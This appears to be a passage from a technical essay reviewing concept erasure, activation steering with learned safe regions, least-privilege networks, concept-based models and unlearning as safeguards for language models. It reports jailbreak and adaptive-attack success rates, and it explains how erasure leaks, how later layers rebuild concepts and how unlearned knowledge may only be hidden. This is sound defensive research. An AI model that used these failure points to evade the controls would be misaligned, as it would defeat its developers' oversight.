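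Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, present a trainable method that reaches the information bound under ideal conditions. One network produces the erased representation, and a second tries to rebuild the original from that representation plus the concept label. They prove that if the rebuilding is exact and the erased representation is independent of the concept, the erased representation retains exactly H(X|A) bits, the most that perfect erasure allows. They report a better trade-off than Obliviator's on the biographies, without using any profession labels in training. The theorem also assumes that the content worth keeping is independent of the concept. Training on a finite sample only approximates exact rebuilding and perfect erasure, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the network a developer trains in practice.

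### Leakage within task groups

If the concept and the task are linked, an eraser that preserves the task signal cannot hide the concept both across all replies and among replies on the same subject. Suppose 80% of the shop's replies with legal advice are about returns, but only 20% of its other replies are. A useful signal for returns might average 1 in replies about returns and 0 elsewhere, whether or not they contain legal advice. It would then average 0.8 over replies with legal advice and 0.2 over the rest, but linear guardedness requires these averages to be equal. The eraser must either remove the returns signal or make it depend on legal advice among replies on the same subject. In the second case, someone who knows that a reply is about returns can use the signal to help detect legal advice.

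He and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. When a yes-or-no task and a yes-or-no concept are associated, activations with a linear signal for the task cannot linearly guard the concept both over the whole population and within each task group. They call the concept information that remains within the groups "conditional leakage".

The measurement used 19,237 chest X-rays. The permitted task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. After LEACE, two common checks found no problem. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used for fitting, and an attack on the erased data alone reached 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. But among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker who knew that diagnosis could still distinguish those with tubes from those without.

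The alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the averages within each task group instead of over the whole population. The table compares AUROC scores for one of the three image models tested.

| Measure | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear detection of a collapsed lung | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Best attack among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Linear attack among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

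TC-LEACE restored most of the lost usefulness but gave no better protection. Most of the remaining leakage was nonlinear, which neither method addresses. On the facial attributes, TC-LEACE helped mainly when the task and the concept were strongly associated, and its average benefit was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. All these results come from image models. The proof also applies to language-model activations, but the size of the leak may differ.

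An earlier variant of LEACE, from *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), keeps the covariance between the activations and the task unchanged. It has the same conflict, because preserving the task signal makes guarding both ways impossible. The experiments in *LEACE* also contain a hint of the problem. On the biographies, the typical gap between men and women in how often a classifier correctly identified their profession was 0.198. Erasing gender reduced the gap to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the erased data raised it to 0.158.

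### From one layer to a whole model

For security, the shop would need a guarantee that holds on new conversations, including those an adversary writes, but LEACE's guarantee is exact only on the data used to fit it. On new data, the two averages differ slightly, and He and colleagues show that this error grows with the number of entries and shrinks with the number of examples. The hundred or so examples that suffice for a steering vector may therefore be far too few for erasure.

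More examples don't help if the population changes. Suppose every customer next month expects to win in court. In the four-point example, the first entry is then always 1, and the reply agrees with the customer exactly when the second entry is 1. A linear probe can now read the concept perfectly from activations that were linearly guarded a month earlier. An adversary can cause such a change deliberately, because they choose what to write.

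Later layers can also rebuild what an earlier one lost. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* tested this on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using a probe that distinguished memorised text from other text. After the researchers projected out the probe's direction at one layer, the gap between the two kinds of text fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but it had partly recovered two layers later. The model also continued to recite the memorised text, with only a small drop in the probability of each token, so the projection had not removed what produced the recitation.

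*Amnesic Probing* (2020) found more varied results for part of speech in BERT. Removing it linearly at one of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 percentage points, while removing it after the seventh layer lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points. But when the researchers also hid the word itself from the model, removing part of speech at the second layer kept accuracy at 42% or below in every later layer. Recovery therefore depends on what other information is still available to the model.

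In a language model, much of that information is in other tokens. Suppose the customer's expectation is recorded only at a token in the question, and the reply's prediction only at a token in the reply. Even a perfect nonlinear predictor could not determine from either activation alone whether the two agree, so an eraser that treats tokens separately would have nothing to remove. But an attention layer can then bring the two values together, and the next layer can compute whether they match.

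Erasing at every layer would remove some of what the model rebuilds, but each layer could still compute the concept and use it before the next erasure. The proof at each layer would still cover only linear predictors. *LEACE* conjectures that no feasible edit can stop every nonlinear predictor without destroying useful content, unless the developer knows in detail how the data was generated. Training the model to make a concept easier to erase might help, but that changes the weights.

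If the shop's developer applies LEACE at layer 20, they could accurately claim that, across the conversations used for fitting, the average activation at that layer is the same with and without legal advice. The model might still answer a customer who asks whether they could take the shop to court.

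## Keeping activations inside a learned safe region

LEACE applies the same transformation to every activation, whether or not the reply is about to give legal advice. The shop's developer could instead define a safe set of activations, leave those inside it unchanged and move the others into it. Conditional steering also leaves some activations unchanged, but it adds the same vector whenever its condition holds. With a safe set, the boundary determines how far each activation moves and in which direction.

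The idea of keeping activations inside a safe region comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that keeps machines such as robots and aircraft within set limits. During generation, a token's activation changes from layer to layer, and the activation at any one layer changes from token to token. Either sequence is a path through activation space, and a controller can correct the path wherever it leaves the safe region.

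The simplest version needs only one direction. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses it to stop a model drifting away from its default assistant persona. Given a direction v of length one for that persona and a minimum reading τ, the update is:

h ← h + max(0, τ − h·v) v

Activation capping leaves an activation unchanged if it already measures τ or more. The method had useful effects only when applied at several layers at once.

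### A linear boundary at every layer

Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024), in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, train a linear probe for toxic language at every layer and choose a threshold p. An activation is in the safe set if the probe gives toxicity a probability of at most p. They correct each layer separately, using essentially the formula that Zhang and colleagues use to set a steering strength for each activation. If the probability is above p, the formula moves the activation along the probe's weights just far enough to bring the probability down to p. Ideally, they would find the smallest corrections, over all layers together, that keep every activation in its safe set, but that problem has no simple solution because a correction at layer 5 changes what layer 6 computes.

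Cheng and colleagues prove that no smaller correction would work. After the correction, the layer's probe gives a probability of at most p for any prompt. The corrections may be larger in total than if they were computed jointly across layers, but the limit on the probe's probability holds at every layer.

Limiting toxic text also requires assuming that a linear probe can separate toxic text from other text, and that these probes have learned to do so. The probes were 86% to 90% accurate on held-out comments. The researchers then steered 99 continuations from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B that would otherwise have been toxic. The probe scores stayed below p, as the theorem requires. A separate classifier found fewer toxic continuations as p fell, but the toxic share stayed below p only for Mistral.

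The rank correlation between the probes' scores and the classifier's was 0.38 on Mistral, 0.20 on Llama and 0.06 on Pythia. On Pythia, the theorem therefore bounded a score that was almost unrelated to the classifier's measure of toxicity. One possible reason is that the probes were trained on the last token of complete online comments, while the controller applied them to every token of unfinished text.

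### Several constraints at once

A single linear boundary also limits the shape of the safe set. Suppose the activations (3, 1) and (1, 3) are unsafe for different reasons, but (2, 2) is safe. Any linear rule that excludes the first two also excludes (2, 2), because it lies halfway between them. Two linear rules, one limiting each entry to at most 2, classify all three correctly.

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, build a safe set of this kind, which they call a Safety Polytope (SaP). A small trained layer, the concept encoder, first turns the activation h into a list of features f(h). The activation is safe if it satisfies every one of K constraints:

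φₖ·f(h) ≤ ξₖ for k = 1, …, K

Training needs only examples labelled safe or unsafe. It pushes each safe example to satisfy all the constraints and each unsafe one to violate at least one. Some constraints came to specialise in particular harms, although the labels didn't distinguish between harms.

If an activation violates a constraint, SaP searches for the nearest activation that satisfies all the constraints, measuring distance by adding up the sizes of the changes to the entries. The software takes a limited number of small steps towards this activation because no formula gives it directly, and it may stop while the result still violates a constraint. Chen and colleagues do not prove a safety guarantee, and they note that existing theory about learning polytopes depends on strong assumptions that are hard to check in practice.

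Across nine kinds of attack, SaP reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral-8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2-1.5B. MMLU accuracy hardly changed, but Ministral often produced incoherent text under attack. Such text contains no usable harmful answer, so the attack success rate alone overstates how well the defence works.

Chen and colleagues also trained an ordinary neural-network classifier and steered with it in place of the polytope. It classified Llama2's activations more accurately (97% against 91%) but defended the model less well, so, as with probes, accurate detection did not guarantee good steering.

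The number of constraints may matter less than the features. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept encoder with an SAE and trained a separate safe set for each harm. On Qwen3.5-9B, two constraints worked best for 12 of 14 harms. They tested only classification, so it is unknown whether so few constraints would also work well for steering.

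### Control barrier functions

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) allows the boundary to curve freely and replaces SaP's search with a formula. Its method, BarrierSteer, uses a control barrier function b, which is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The controller must keep b's rate of change at or above −αb, where α is the strength. With α = 0.5, b may fall at a rate of up to 1 when it equals 2, but only up to 0.1 when it equals 0.2. It must not fall at the boundary, and it must rise outside the safe set.

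A system that starts in the safe set and obeys this rule stays there if the engineers have described its movements correctly. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) warns that noise and modelling errors can still push it out. The definition also requires that, in every state, some available control satisfies the rule. That can be difficult for a robot with weak motors, but software can replace an activation with any vector. For language models, the difficulty is defining the boundary, because nobody can write a formula for harmful text as an engineer can for the position of a wall.

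BarrierSteer learns its barriers from labelled replies. In the main experiments, it used four small neural networks per model, all taking layer 20 activations as input. Every token in a harmful reply counted as unsafe, even harmless opening words. This produced about 2.75 million labelled activations per model.

Let hₜ₋₁ be the activation at the previous token and hₜ the one the model proposes now. BarrierSteer looks for the movement u closest to the proposed movement that satisfies every barrier's rule:

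minimise ‖u − (hₜ − hₜ₋₁)‖² subject to ∇bₖ(hₜ)·u + α bₖ(hₜ) ≥ 0 for every barrier k

The gradient ∇bₖ points in the direction in which barrier k rises fastest, so ∇bₖ·u estimates how much the movement u raises that barrier. The new activation is hₜ₋₁ + u. If the proposed activation is already inside the safe set, the software leaves it unchanged.

Suppose there is one barrier, b(h) = 2 − h₁, where h₁ is the first entry of the activation h. The safe set contains every activation whose first entry is at most 2. The previous activation is (1.5, 1), the proposed activation is (3, 1), and the strength is 1.

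1. The proposed activation has b = 2 − 3 = −1, so it is outside.
2. The gradient is (−1, 0), because b rises when the first entry falls.
3. The rule becomes −u₁ − 1 ≥ 0, so the first entry of u can be at most −1.
4. The proposed movement is (1.5, 0). The closest permitted movement is (−1, 0).
5. The new activation is (1.5, 1) + (−1, 0) = (0.5, 1), which is inside, with b = 1.5.

With a strength of 0.5, the rule is −u₁ − 0.5 ≥ 0. The movement is (−0.5, 0), so the new activation is (1, 1), which is also inside. Even a strength of 0.01 gives (1.49, 1). The correction starts from the previous activation, so at low strength it mainly cancels the movement towards the boundary.

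One update doesn't always bring the activation inside the safe region, as Tran and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the previous activation was (5, 1), the model's next activation would be (3, 1), and the strength is again 1. That move already raises b by 2, more than the 1 the rule requires, so the software makes no correction and the activation stays outside. This could happen at the first token of a reply, when the previous activation comes from the customer's message. The formula that Cheng and colleagues use would move (3, 1) to the boundary at (2, 1). BarrierSteer can fit a more complicated region, but it doesn't guarantee that one update will bring the activation inside.

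To handle several barriers with one formula, BarrierSteer combines them into a smooth approximation of the lowest:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σₖ exp(−κ bₖ(h))

B is never higher than the lowest barrier, so if B is at least zero, the activation satisfies every barrier. A large κ keeps B close to the lowest barrier. Tran and colleagues prove that their correction satisfies the rule for B. If the activation then moves as their local model assumes, it stays inside the combined set after entering it, and any violation shrinks by a factor of at least e^α per unit of time. The proof assumes that the barriers are smooth and that the activation's next small movement resembles its last one.

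### How well BarrierSteer worked

Tran and colleagues tested four models against nine fixed kinds of attack and one adaptive attack, which adjusts its prompts to the defended model. They trained the barriers on replies to all nine fixed kinds, using 320 harmful requests, and tested them on 80 other requests. The fixed attacks therefore measure how well the barriers handle new requests, and only the adaptive attack tests them against a kind of attack that was not used in training. The table gives attack success rates.

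| Model | Fixed attacks, unsteered | With SaP | With BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, unsteered | With SaP | With BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 70.0% | 67.3% | 53.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 23.9% | 0.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 6.9% | 1.3% | 72.0% | 76.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 5.4% | 0.7% | 62.0% | 63.3% | 24.8% |

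SaP did much worse on Ministral here than in its original tests. Tran and colleagues attribute this drop to their stricter separation of training and test requests, and BarrierSteer's advantage to its nonlinear boundaries. The second explanation is incomplete because SaP's concept encoder is also nonlinear, so SaP's boundaries are linear only in the encoder's features.

The adaptive results are more informative about security, and the Gemma result is weak. Repeated runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. At the six other steering strengths in the same series, the attack succeeded 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 70% without steering. BarrierSteer may therefore have done little to stop the adaptive attack on Gemma, even though it stopped every fixed attack.

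The side effects were mostly small at the strengths used for these results.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, unsteered | With BarrierSteer | MMLU accuracy, unsteered | With BarrierSteer | GSM8K accuracy, unsteered | With BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 28.0% | 32.0% | 71.9% | 71.9% | 74.2% | 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 20.4% | 21.0% | 64.7% | 63.1% | 64.2% | 62.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 41.6% | 43.4% | 46.5% | 46.6% | 20.9% | 20.9% |
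| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6% | 29.4% | 55.7% | 55.7% | 24.9% | 13.0% |

Qwen's maths score fell by almost half, and by just as much at a tenth of the strength. SaP, a fixed steering vector, and projection all caused nearly the same drop, so the cause may be something these methods share rather than the barriers.

The paper gives the strength as 0.01, but its detailed results show that the figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama come from a strength of 0.1. On Ministral, the adaptive attack succeeded 61% of the time at 0.01, compared with 20% at 0.1. On Qwen, raising the strength from 0.01 to 1 cut adaptive attack success from 25% to 3%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 29% to 77% and MMLU accuracy fell from 56% to 38%.

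BarrierSteer is much faster than SaP. Each correction took 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 191 milliseconds for SaP with its usual 100 steps. The speedup was smaller over complete replies, because running the model takes most of the time. One set of replies took 35 seconds without steering, 39 with BarrierSteer and 102 with SaP.

Tran and colleagues tested whether detection alone explained the protection. On Gemma, they used the same barriers to decide when to intervene, but replaced BarrierSteer's corrections with a fixed operation. The fixed attacks succeeded 18% of the time when that operation was adding a fixed vector and 12.5% when it was projection, compared with 0% under BarrierSteer's own corrections.

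The shop would also want to know whether a barrier can restrict one topic without affecting others. In another experiment on Qwen, the researchers trained a separate barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm. The copyright barrier alone reduced harmful replies across all 14 kinds from 22.8% to 5.7%. This broad effect is good for general safety but suggests that the barrier wasn't specific to copyright. These tests used a strength of 1, the setting at which Qwen had refused most harmless requests in the earlier experiment.

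Combining all 14 barriers with κ set to 0.01 reduced harmful replies to 0.9%. At that setting, the formula for B subtracts about 264 from the barriers' average when their readings are similar. Even if every reading were 100, B would be about −164, so any correction would be extremely strong. The experiment measured only harmful replies, so it doesn't show whether the combination was selective or simply disrupted the model.

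### What the guarantee leaves out

BarrierSteer's theorem concerns the learned boundary, so it still holds when the activations for a legal opinion stay inside that boundary. Tran and colleagues say they offer no worst-case guarantee for text. Their training data cover only some harms, and later layers can produce unsafe text from an activation that looks safe at layer 20.

The theorem is also weaker than its wording suggests at the strengths that preserve the model's abilities. At a strength of 0.1, it guarantees that a violation shrinks by about 10% per unit of time, and at 0.01, by only 1%. The theorem describes smooth movement from the proposed activation, while the software makes a single jump from the previous activation. It therefore doesn't explain the large reductions in attack success, which are experimental results.

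Other methods try to predict where the activations are heading. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) learns a value meant to indicate whether generation is heading towards unsafe text. When the value falls below a threshold, the method searches nearby activations for the one with the highest value. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) approximates each layer with a linear model, so that its corrections can account for what later layers will do. Better prediction could reduce unnecessary corrections, but even a method that predicts perfectly will fail if its learned value or direction doesn't track the harm.

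### Errors that better training cannot remove

Sometimes the controller doesn't receive enough information to choose correctly. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (Li and Shen, 2026) studies controllers that choose whether a model should assist, ask for clarification or refuse. If two requests give a controller the same input, it must treat them the same way, however well it was trained.

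Li and Shen give an example from SmolLM2, a small open model, in which the controller received two on/off SAE features. Both features were off for two requests under the same policy. One was for permitted help with an acknowledgment, an accessible meeting and a referral, and the other was for fabricated supporting documents. Human raters scored each possible response, and the table shows their scores converted to losses, where 0 is best.

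| Request | Clarify | Refuse | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted help | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
| Fabricated documents | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| Average | 0.425 | 0.3125 | 0.400 |

A controller with full information would assist with the first and refuse the second, for an average loss of 0.050. With only the two features, its best option is to refuse both, for a loss of 0.3125. No rule that uses the same input can reduce this difference of 0.2625.

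A controller's excess loss can be divided into losses from missing information, restrictions on the rules it may use, and imperfect fitting. For one set of 16 features in Qwen2.5, these were 0.060, 0.047 and 0.022, respectively. Better training could remove only the loss from imperfect fitting. On 96 SmolLM2 requests from policy areas not used to choose the features, the loss from missing information was 0.117 with one sparse autoencoder (SAE) and 0.108 with another, even when the controller also received the policy text.

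The researchers chose the pair in the table afterwards as an illustration. The losses measure the quality of responses as well as safety, so these figures aren't rates of harm. They also don't show that two features are always too few. Two on/off features can distinguish four cases, so the right two are enough to signal three responses. The gap often disappeared with more features, but a rule that just stores a separate answer for every test request would also close it.

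BarrierSteer's barriers receive the whole activation, so they should lose less information than two features would. But they still lack information that is not in the conversation, such as the account type. Before building a controller, the developer can look for such problems by grouping labelled test requests that would give the controller the same input and finding the best single response for each group. They need to check whole groups because every pair of requests can share an acceptable response even when the group has none. This happens, for example, if the acceptable responses are clarifying or assisting for one request, clarifying or refusing for a second, and assisting or refusing for a third. If the best response for a group is often wrong, the controller needs a different input.

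## Building the restriction into the model

A safe set works only if the controller recognises each bad activation and moves it far enough, at every token of every reply. If the model couldn't carry out the computation behind a legal opinion, the controller would have nothing to recognise or move. Rauba and colleagues base their case for least privilege on this idea. They argue that after alignment training, steering and filtering, the weights still encode the computations that produce unwanted text, and some prompt may trigger them. When a safeguard outside the model fails, the model therefore still has all its capabilities.

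This is a good reason to run the model with less computation where possible. But the shop cares more about which computations its customers can reach than about how much computation they can reach.

### Nested least-privilege networks

Most of a transformer's weights sit in matrices, which are grids of numbers that turn one vector into another. A nested least-privilege network limits what each matrix can do, in four steps:

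1. Factor the matrix W into two smaller ones, A and B. Each row aᵢ of A takes a measurement of the input x, and the matching column bᵢ of B is the vector that the layer writes in proportion to it. The output is (a₁·x)b₁ + (a₂·x)b₂ and so on.
2. Order the terms. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, supplies starting factors with the most influential first.
3. Choose a setting g and keep only the first g terms. The output has as many entries as before, so the rest of the model runs as usual, and the developer can restore the other terms at any time.
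4. Train the factors so that the model still works at low settings.

The first toy example used the activation (3, 1) and the legal direction (0.6, 0.8). If a matrix has a₁ = (0.6, 0.8), b₁ = (2, 2), a₂ = (0.8, −0.6) and b₂ = (1, −1), the activation measures 2.6 along a₁ and 1.8 along a₂. With both terms, the output is 2.6 × (2, 2) + 1.8 × (1, −1) = (7, 3.4). With only the first term, it is (5.2, 5.2).

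At setting 1, every output is a multiple of (2, 2), so the outputs form a line. At setting 2, the outputs can be any combination of (2, 2) and (1, −1), which covers the whole plane, including that line. For larger matrices too, the outputs at setting g are combinations of the first g columns of B, and raising the setting by one adds a column without removing any.

This containment also requires the rows of A to be linearly independent. If a₁ and a₂ were identical, the outputs at setting 2 would all be multiples of (3, 1), and almost none of them would lie on the line. The rows start at right angles, so this is unlikely to matter in practice.

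More importantly, the containment describes one matrix over all possible inputs. For a given input, the two settings produce different outputs, which later layers may turn into different words. So a customer on the lower setting could in principle receive a legal opinion that the full model would have declined to give.

The example also shows why using fewer computations doesn't necessarily exclude a chosen concept. The first row of A is the legal direction, so at setting 1 the matrix passes on the legal measurement in full and discards everything else. The decomposition orders terms by their influence on the output, and a concept the shop wants to forbid may be among the most influential.

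Training is necessary because simply cutting terms from an ordinary model ruins its predictions well before the setting gets low. At each training step, Rauba and colleagues run the model once at the full setting and once at a random lower one. They then minimise:

e^(−s₁) L(full) + s₁ + e^(−s₂) L(g) + s₂

Here L is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and s₁ and s₂ are learned numbers that balance the two runs. After being trained this way on MiniPile, a general collection of text, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B predicted text almost as well at every reduced setting except the lowest as they did at the full setting.

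This training is awkward for security because it teaches the model to predict whatever the training text contains, even at low settings, and a general collection contains plenty of law. The better the training works, the more legal ability the model probably keeps at a low setting. Any selective restriction has to come from something other than this training.

### What the lower settings removed

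Rauba and colleagues first trained three small models on puzzles with up to ten levels of difficulty. The models had to judge whether brackets match, whether one string is longer than another, and whether a string contains a given sequence. The table compares accuracy at the full setting and at one sixteenth of it.

| Task | Pythia-1B, full | One sixteenth | Qwen2.5-0.5B, full | One sixteenth | Llama-3.2-1B, full | One sixteenth |
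|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching brackets | 99% | 87% | 99% | 92% | 100% | 98% |
| Comparing lengths | 99% | 96% | 99% | 71% | 100% | 96% |
| Finding a sequence | 100% | 76% | 100% | 78% | 100% | 97% |

Llama lost at most four percentage points when fifteen sixteenths of its terms were removed. Across the models, most of the losses were on hard puzzles, while performance on easy ones stayed nearly perfect at moderate settings. That suits a developer who wants to grant less privilege on easy requests, but it is a problem for the shop. Telling a customer that they would probably win a case about a broken sofa is easy for a language model, so that ability might be among the last to disappear.

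A second experiment tested whether a low setting removes an ability or only hides it. The researchers told Pythia-1B to refuse the bracket puzzles and write a poem about the moon instead, and its accuracy fell to near chance. But with 512 or more of its 2,048 terms, a linear probe on the last layer's activations could still identify the right answer almost as accurately as the model normally did. With 64 terms or fewer, the probe's accuracy also fell to near chance.

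Rauba and colleagues call this "true capacity suppression". The instruction clearly hid an answer that the model had computed, and the low setting did more than hide it. Still, the probe was linear and read only one layer, and the researchers did not try to retrain the ability. At those settings, the model also failed the puzzles when asked normally. The experiment shows that a severe enough cut can destroy an ability, but not that it can do so without damaging related abilities.

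The third experiment, on Qwen2.5-0.5B, comes closer to that. The researchers replaced the matrices in the layers that process each token separately, and gave each matrix its own setting. They lowered the settings one at a time and measured accuracy on exam questions in biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics. Most changes had little effect, but a few lowered accuracy much more in some subjects than in others.

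They then searched for combinations of up to nine such reductions and adjusted the settings more finely. The search favoured low accuracy in the target subjects and penalised any loss of more than one percentage point elsewhere. They report that the method could suppress chemistry alone, or chemistry and biology together, with "no degradation in other performance metrics", although elsewhere they describe the collateral damage as limited. A developer who copies this procedure should check the winning combination on questions not used in the search.

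This is evidence of selectivity in a very small model, but it doesn't show that the chemistry was gone. The probe test covered only the bracket puzzles, and the reduced matrices were only part of the network. Attention layers still carried information between tokens, and the residual stream still carried whatever earlier layers had written. Rauba and colleagues' warning that suppressed abilities may be recoverable therefore applies here too. They add that their settings "are not standalone guarantees for safety".

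### Predictions that pass through named concepts

A nested network has settings but no labels. By contrast, Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, the model that did poorly at correcting missed medical hazards, to express its predictions in terms of named concepts. Steerling is a diffusion language model, so it starts with blank positions and fills them in over several passes instead of writing strictly from left to right.

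Just before each prediction, the model rebuilds its internal state as a sum of three parts, as Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains. The first part comes from concepts that the company labelled in the training data, the second from concepts the model discovered on its own, and the third is a leftover residual. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* puts the numbers at about 33,000 labelled concepts and 100,000 discovered ones. A token's score is a linear function of the sum, so it splits exactly into one contribution per concept, plus one from the residual:

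score = Σ aᵢ(u·kᵢ) + Σ bⱼ(u·dⱼ) + u·ε

Here u is the list of weights for that token, the k's are the vectors for labelled concepts, the d's are the vectors for discovered concepts, and ε is the residual. The strengths a and b depend on the text. The software switches off a labelled concept by setting its strength to zero.

Suppose the token "court" scores 4.0. A labelled concept for legal relations between tenants and landlords contributes 2.0, another for settling disputes 0.7, a discovered concept 0.9 and the residual 0.4. Switching off the tenant-landlord concept removes exactly 2.0, leaving "court" with a score of 2.0. If every other token scores below that, the model still writes "court".

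The arithmetic guarantees that the named concept's contribution is gone, but related labelled concepts, the discovered concepts and the residual can still supply some of its meaning. The developer could switch off the related concepts too, if they can find them all among 33,000, and could inspect the discovered concepts one by one. The residual has no parts to inspect, and removing it would presumably make the text worse.

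The model divides its state into concepts only after the transformer layers have run, so switching off a concept changes what the model writes but doesn't stop the earlier layers from computing that concept. In that respect, the control is more like a restriction on the last layer than a reduction in privilege.

The published evidence for switching concepts off comes mainly from the company and consists of examples. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) uses a prompt from a tenant whose landlord won't return a deposit. Without intervention, the model discusses legal action, lawyers and mediation. Nguyen presents switching off the tenant and landlord concept as a way to stop this. Nguyen calls the operation unlearning, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who controls the software can undo it.

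Nguyen's only systematic test was of adding concepts. Across 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, the average score a language model judge gave for the concept's presence rose from 0.015 to 0.783, while the quality score fell from 1.633 to 1.371, or about 16%. These are the company's own figures, and they are little evidence that a concept can be kept out, because the developer would have to close every route to it rather than find one that works.

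Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes finding the concepts behind a harmful output and suppressing them while the model runs. Its example is a prompt that leads to instructions for explosives. This method could help a developer fix a known failure quickly, but someone has to notice the failure first, and the next harmful reply may depend on different concepts.

*Steerling-8B*, a commentary posted on a discussion forum, raises the deeper objection that training a model to match its concepts to human labels could make it look interpretable even if those concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The objection holds for everything before the last step, but not quite for the last step itself, where each concept changes the scores by a known amount. The earlier layers may reach a decision for one reason and express it through concepts with plausible names. The medical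 tests described earlier are a reason to worry about this, since changing concepts related to the hazard worked no better than changing random ones.

### Training that gathers a concept together

Linear erasure fails when a concept is spread nonlinearly through the activations. A developer could therefore retrain the model to make the concept easier to separate. *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (Yang, Chen et al., 2025) proposes one such method, concept concentration (COCA).

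COCA changes the replies used in training. OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrites the standard refusal to each harmful request, adding reasoning about the request, a list of the concepts involved, and a check for unsafe concepts before the refusal itself. The researchers mixed 10,000 harmful requests with 60,000 helpful instructions. They hope that a model trained to name the harmful concept before it replies will also concentrate information about harm in a small part of its activations.

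They combined these replies with LoFiT and ReFT, two existing methods for training a change to the activations. LoFiT adds a learned vector to the output of attention heads. ReFT replaces the part of an activation that lies in a small learned subspace. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, with attack success averaged over six kinds of jailbreak. Circuit breakers are an existing defence that trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful requests, and affine concept editing (ACE) is a linear edit that needs no training.

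| Method | Attack success rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoFiT, ordinary replies | 44.9% | 54.7% |
| LoFiT, COCA replies | 10.4% | 56.5% |
| ReFT, ordinary replies | 44.3% | 55.2% |
| ReFT, COCA replies | 22.4% | 55.9% |
| Circuit breakers, no COCA | 7.8% | 55.4% |
| ACE, no COCA | 9.3% | 7.3% |

On Qwen-2.5-7B, COCA cut LoFiT's attack success rate from 40.0% to 16.9% while also reducing refusals of safe prompts from 32.8% to 21.2%. Circuit breakers stopped more attacks than COCA on both models, but Yang and colleagues point out that they can make a model produce random or repetitive text. COCA's weakest result was on attacks that disguise a request as code, which succeeded 36% of the time on Llama.

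It is less clear how much of COCA's benefit comes from its concepts. LoFiT also improved greatly, to 17.1% on Llama and 18.6% on Qwen, when the researchers trained it on an alternative set of replies that contain safety reasoning but not COCA's list of concepts. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reasoning before answering. The concepts do seem to help, because when the researchers replaced them with one generic label, all six kinds of attack succeeded more often, and the success rates of two kinds rose by more than 30 percentage points.

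Plots of the activations at layer 16 show harmful and harmless prompts further apart after COCA training, which fits the intended explanation. A direct test would be to train a model with COCA, apply a linear eraser and measure what other predictors could still recover. The main results don't include this test. They are refusal counts, and they include ACE only on models without COCA training.

The theory behind the method is also weaker than it looks. Yang and colleagues state a theorem that any eraser that makes activations independent of a concept while keeping some other information must change them at least as much as replacing them all with their average would. A simple counterexample is an activation whose first entry carries the concept and whose second entry is unrelated to it. Replacing the first entry with its average erases the concept, leaves the second entry intact, and changes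 the activations less than averaging both entries would. The difficulty they describe does arise when harmful and harmless content are entangled, but not for every nonlinear concept. A second result, that training gathers the concept into one direction, assumes a simplified model with separate outputs for the concept and the reply. They acknowledge that the models they trained lack this separation.

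For the shop, COCA would mean rewriting training replies so that the model first identifies when a customer is asking for an opinion on their own legal position. This targets the behaviour in the policy more precisely than a general direction for law does. The model can still give the opinion, and the customer's wording can affect whether it detects the request.

### Unlearning and hidden knowledge

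Unlearning is the permanent alternative. The developer trains the model further until it no longer shows some chosen knowledge, then deploys only the changed weights. The shop's legal department would therefore need a second model.

After unlearning, a model may have lost the information, or it may have learned not to reveal it. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes a test that Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger published in 2024 to tell these apart. The test trains the model on some of the facts it should have forgotten, then measures its accuracy on the rest. The facts are unrelated to each other, so learning some can't reveal the others. If accuracy on the rest recovers, the information was still in the weights. In their experiments, accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

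In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked inside models that other researchers had put through unlearning. The unlearning targeted WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

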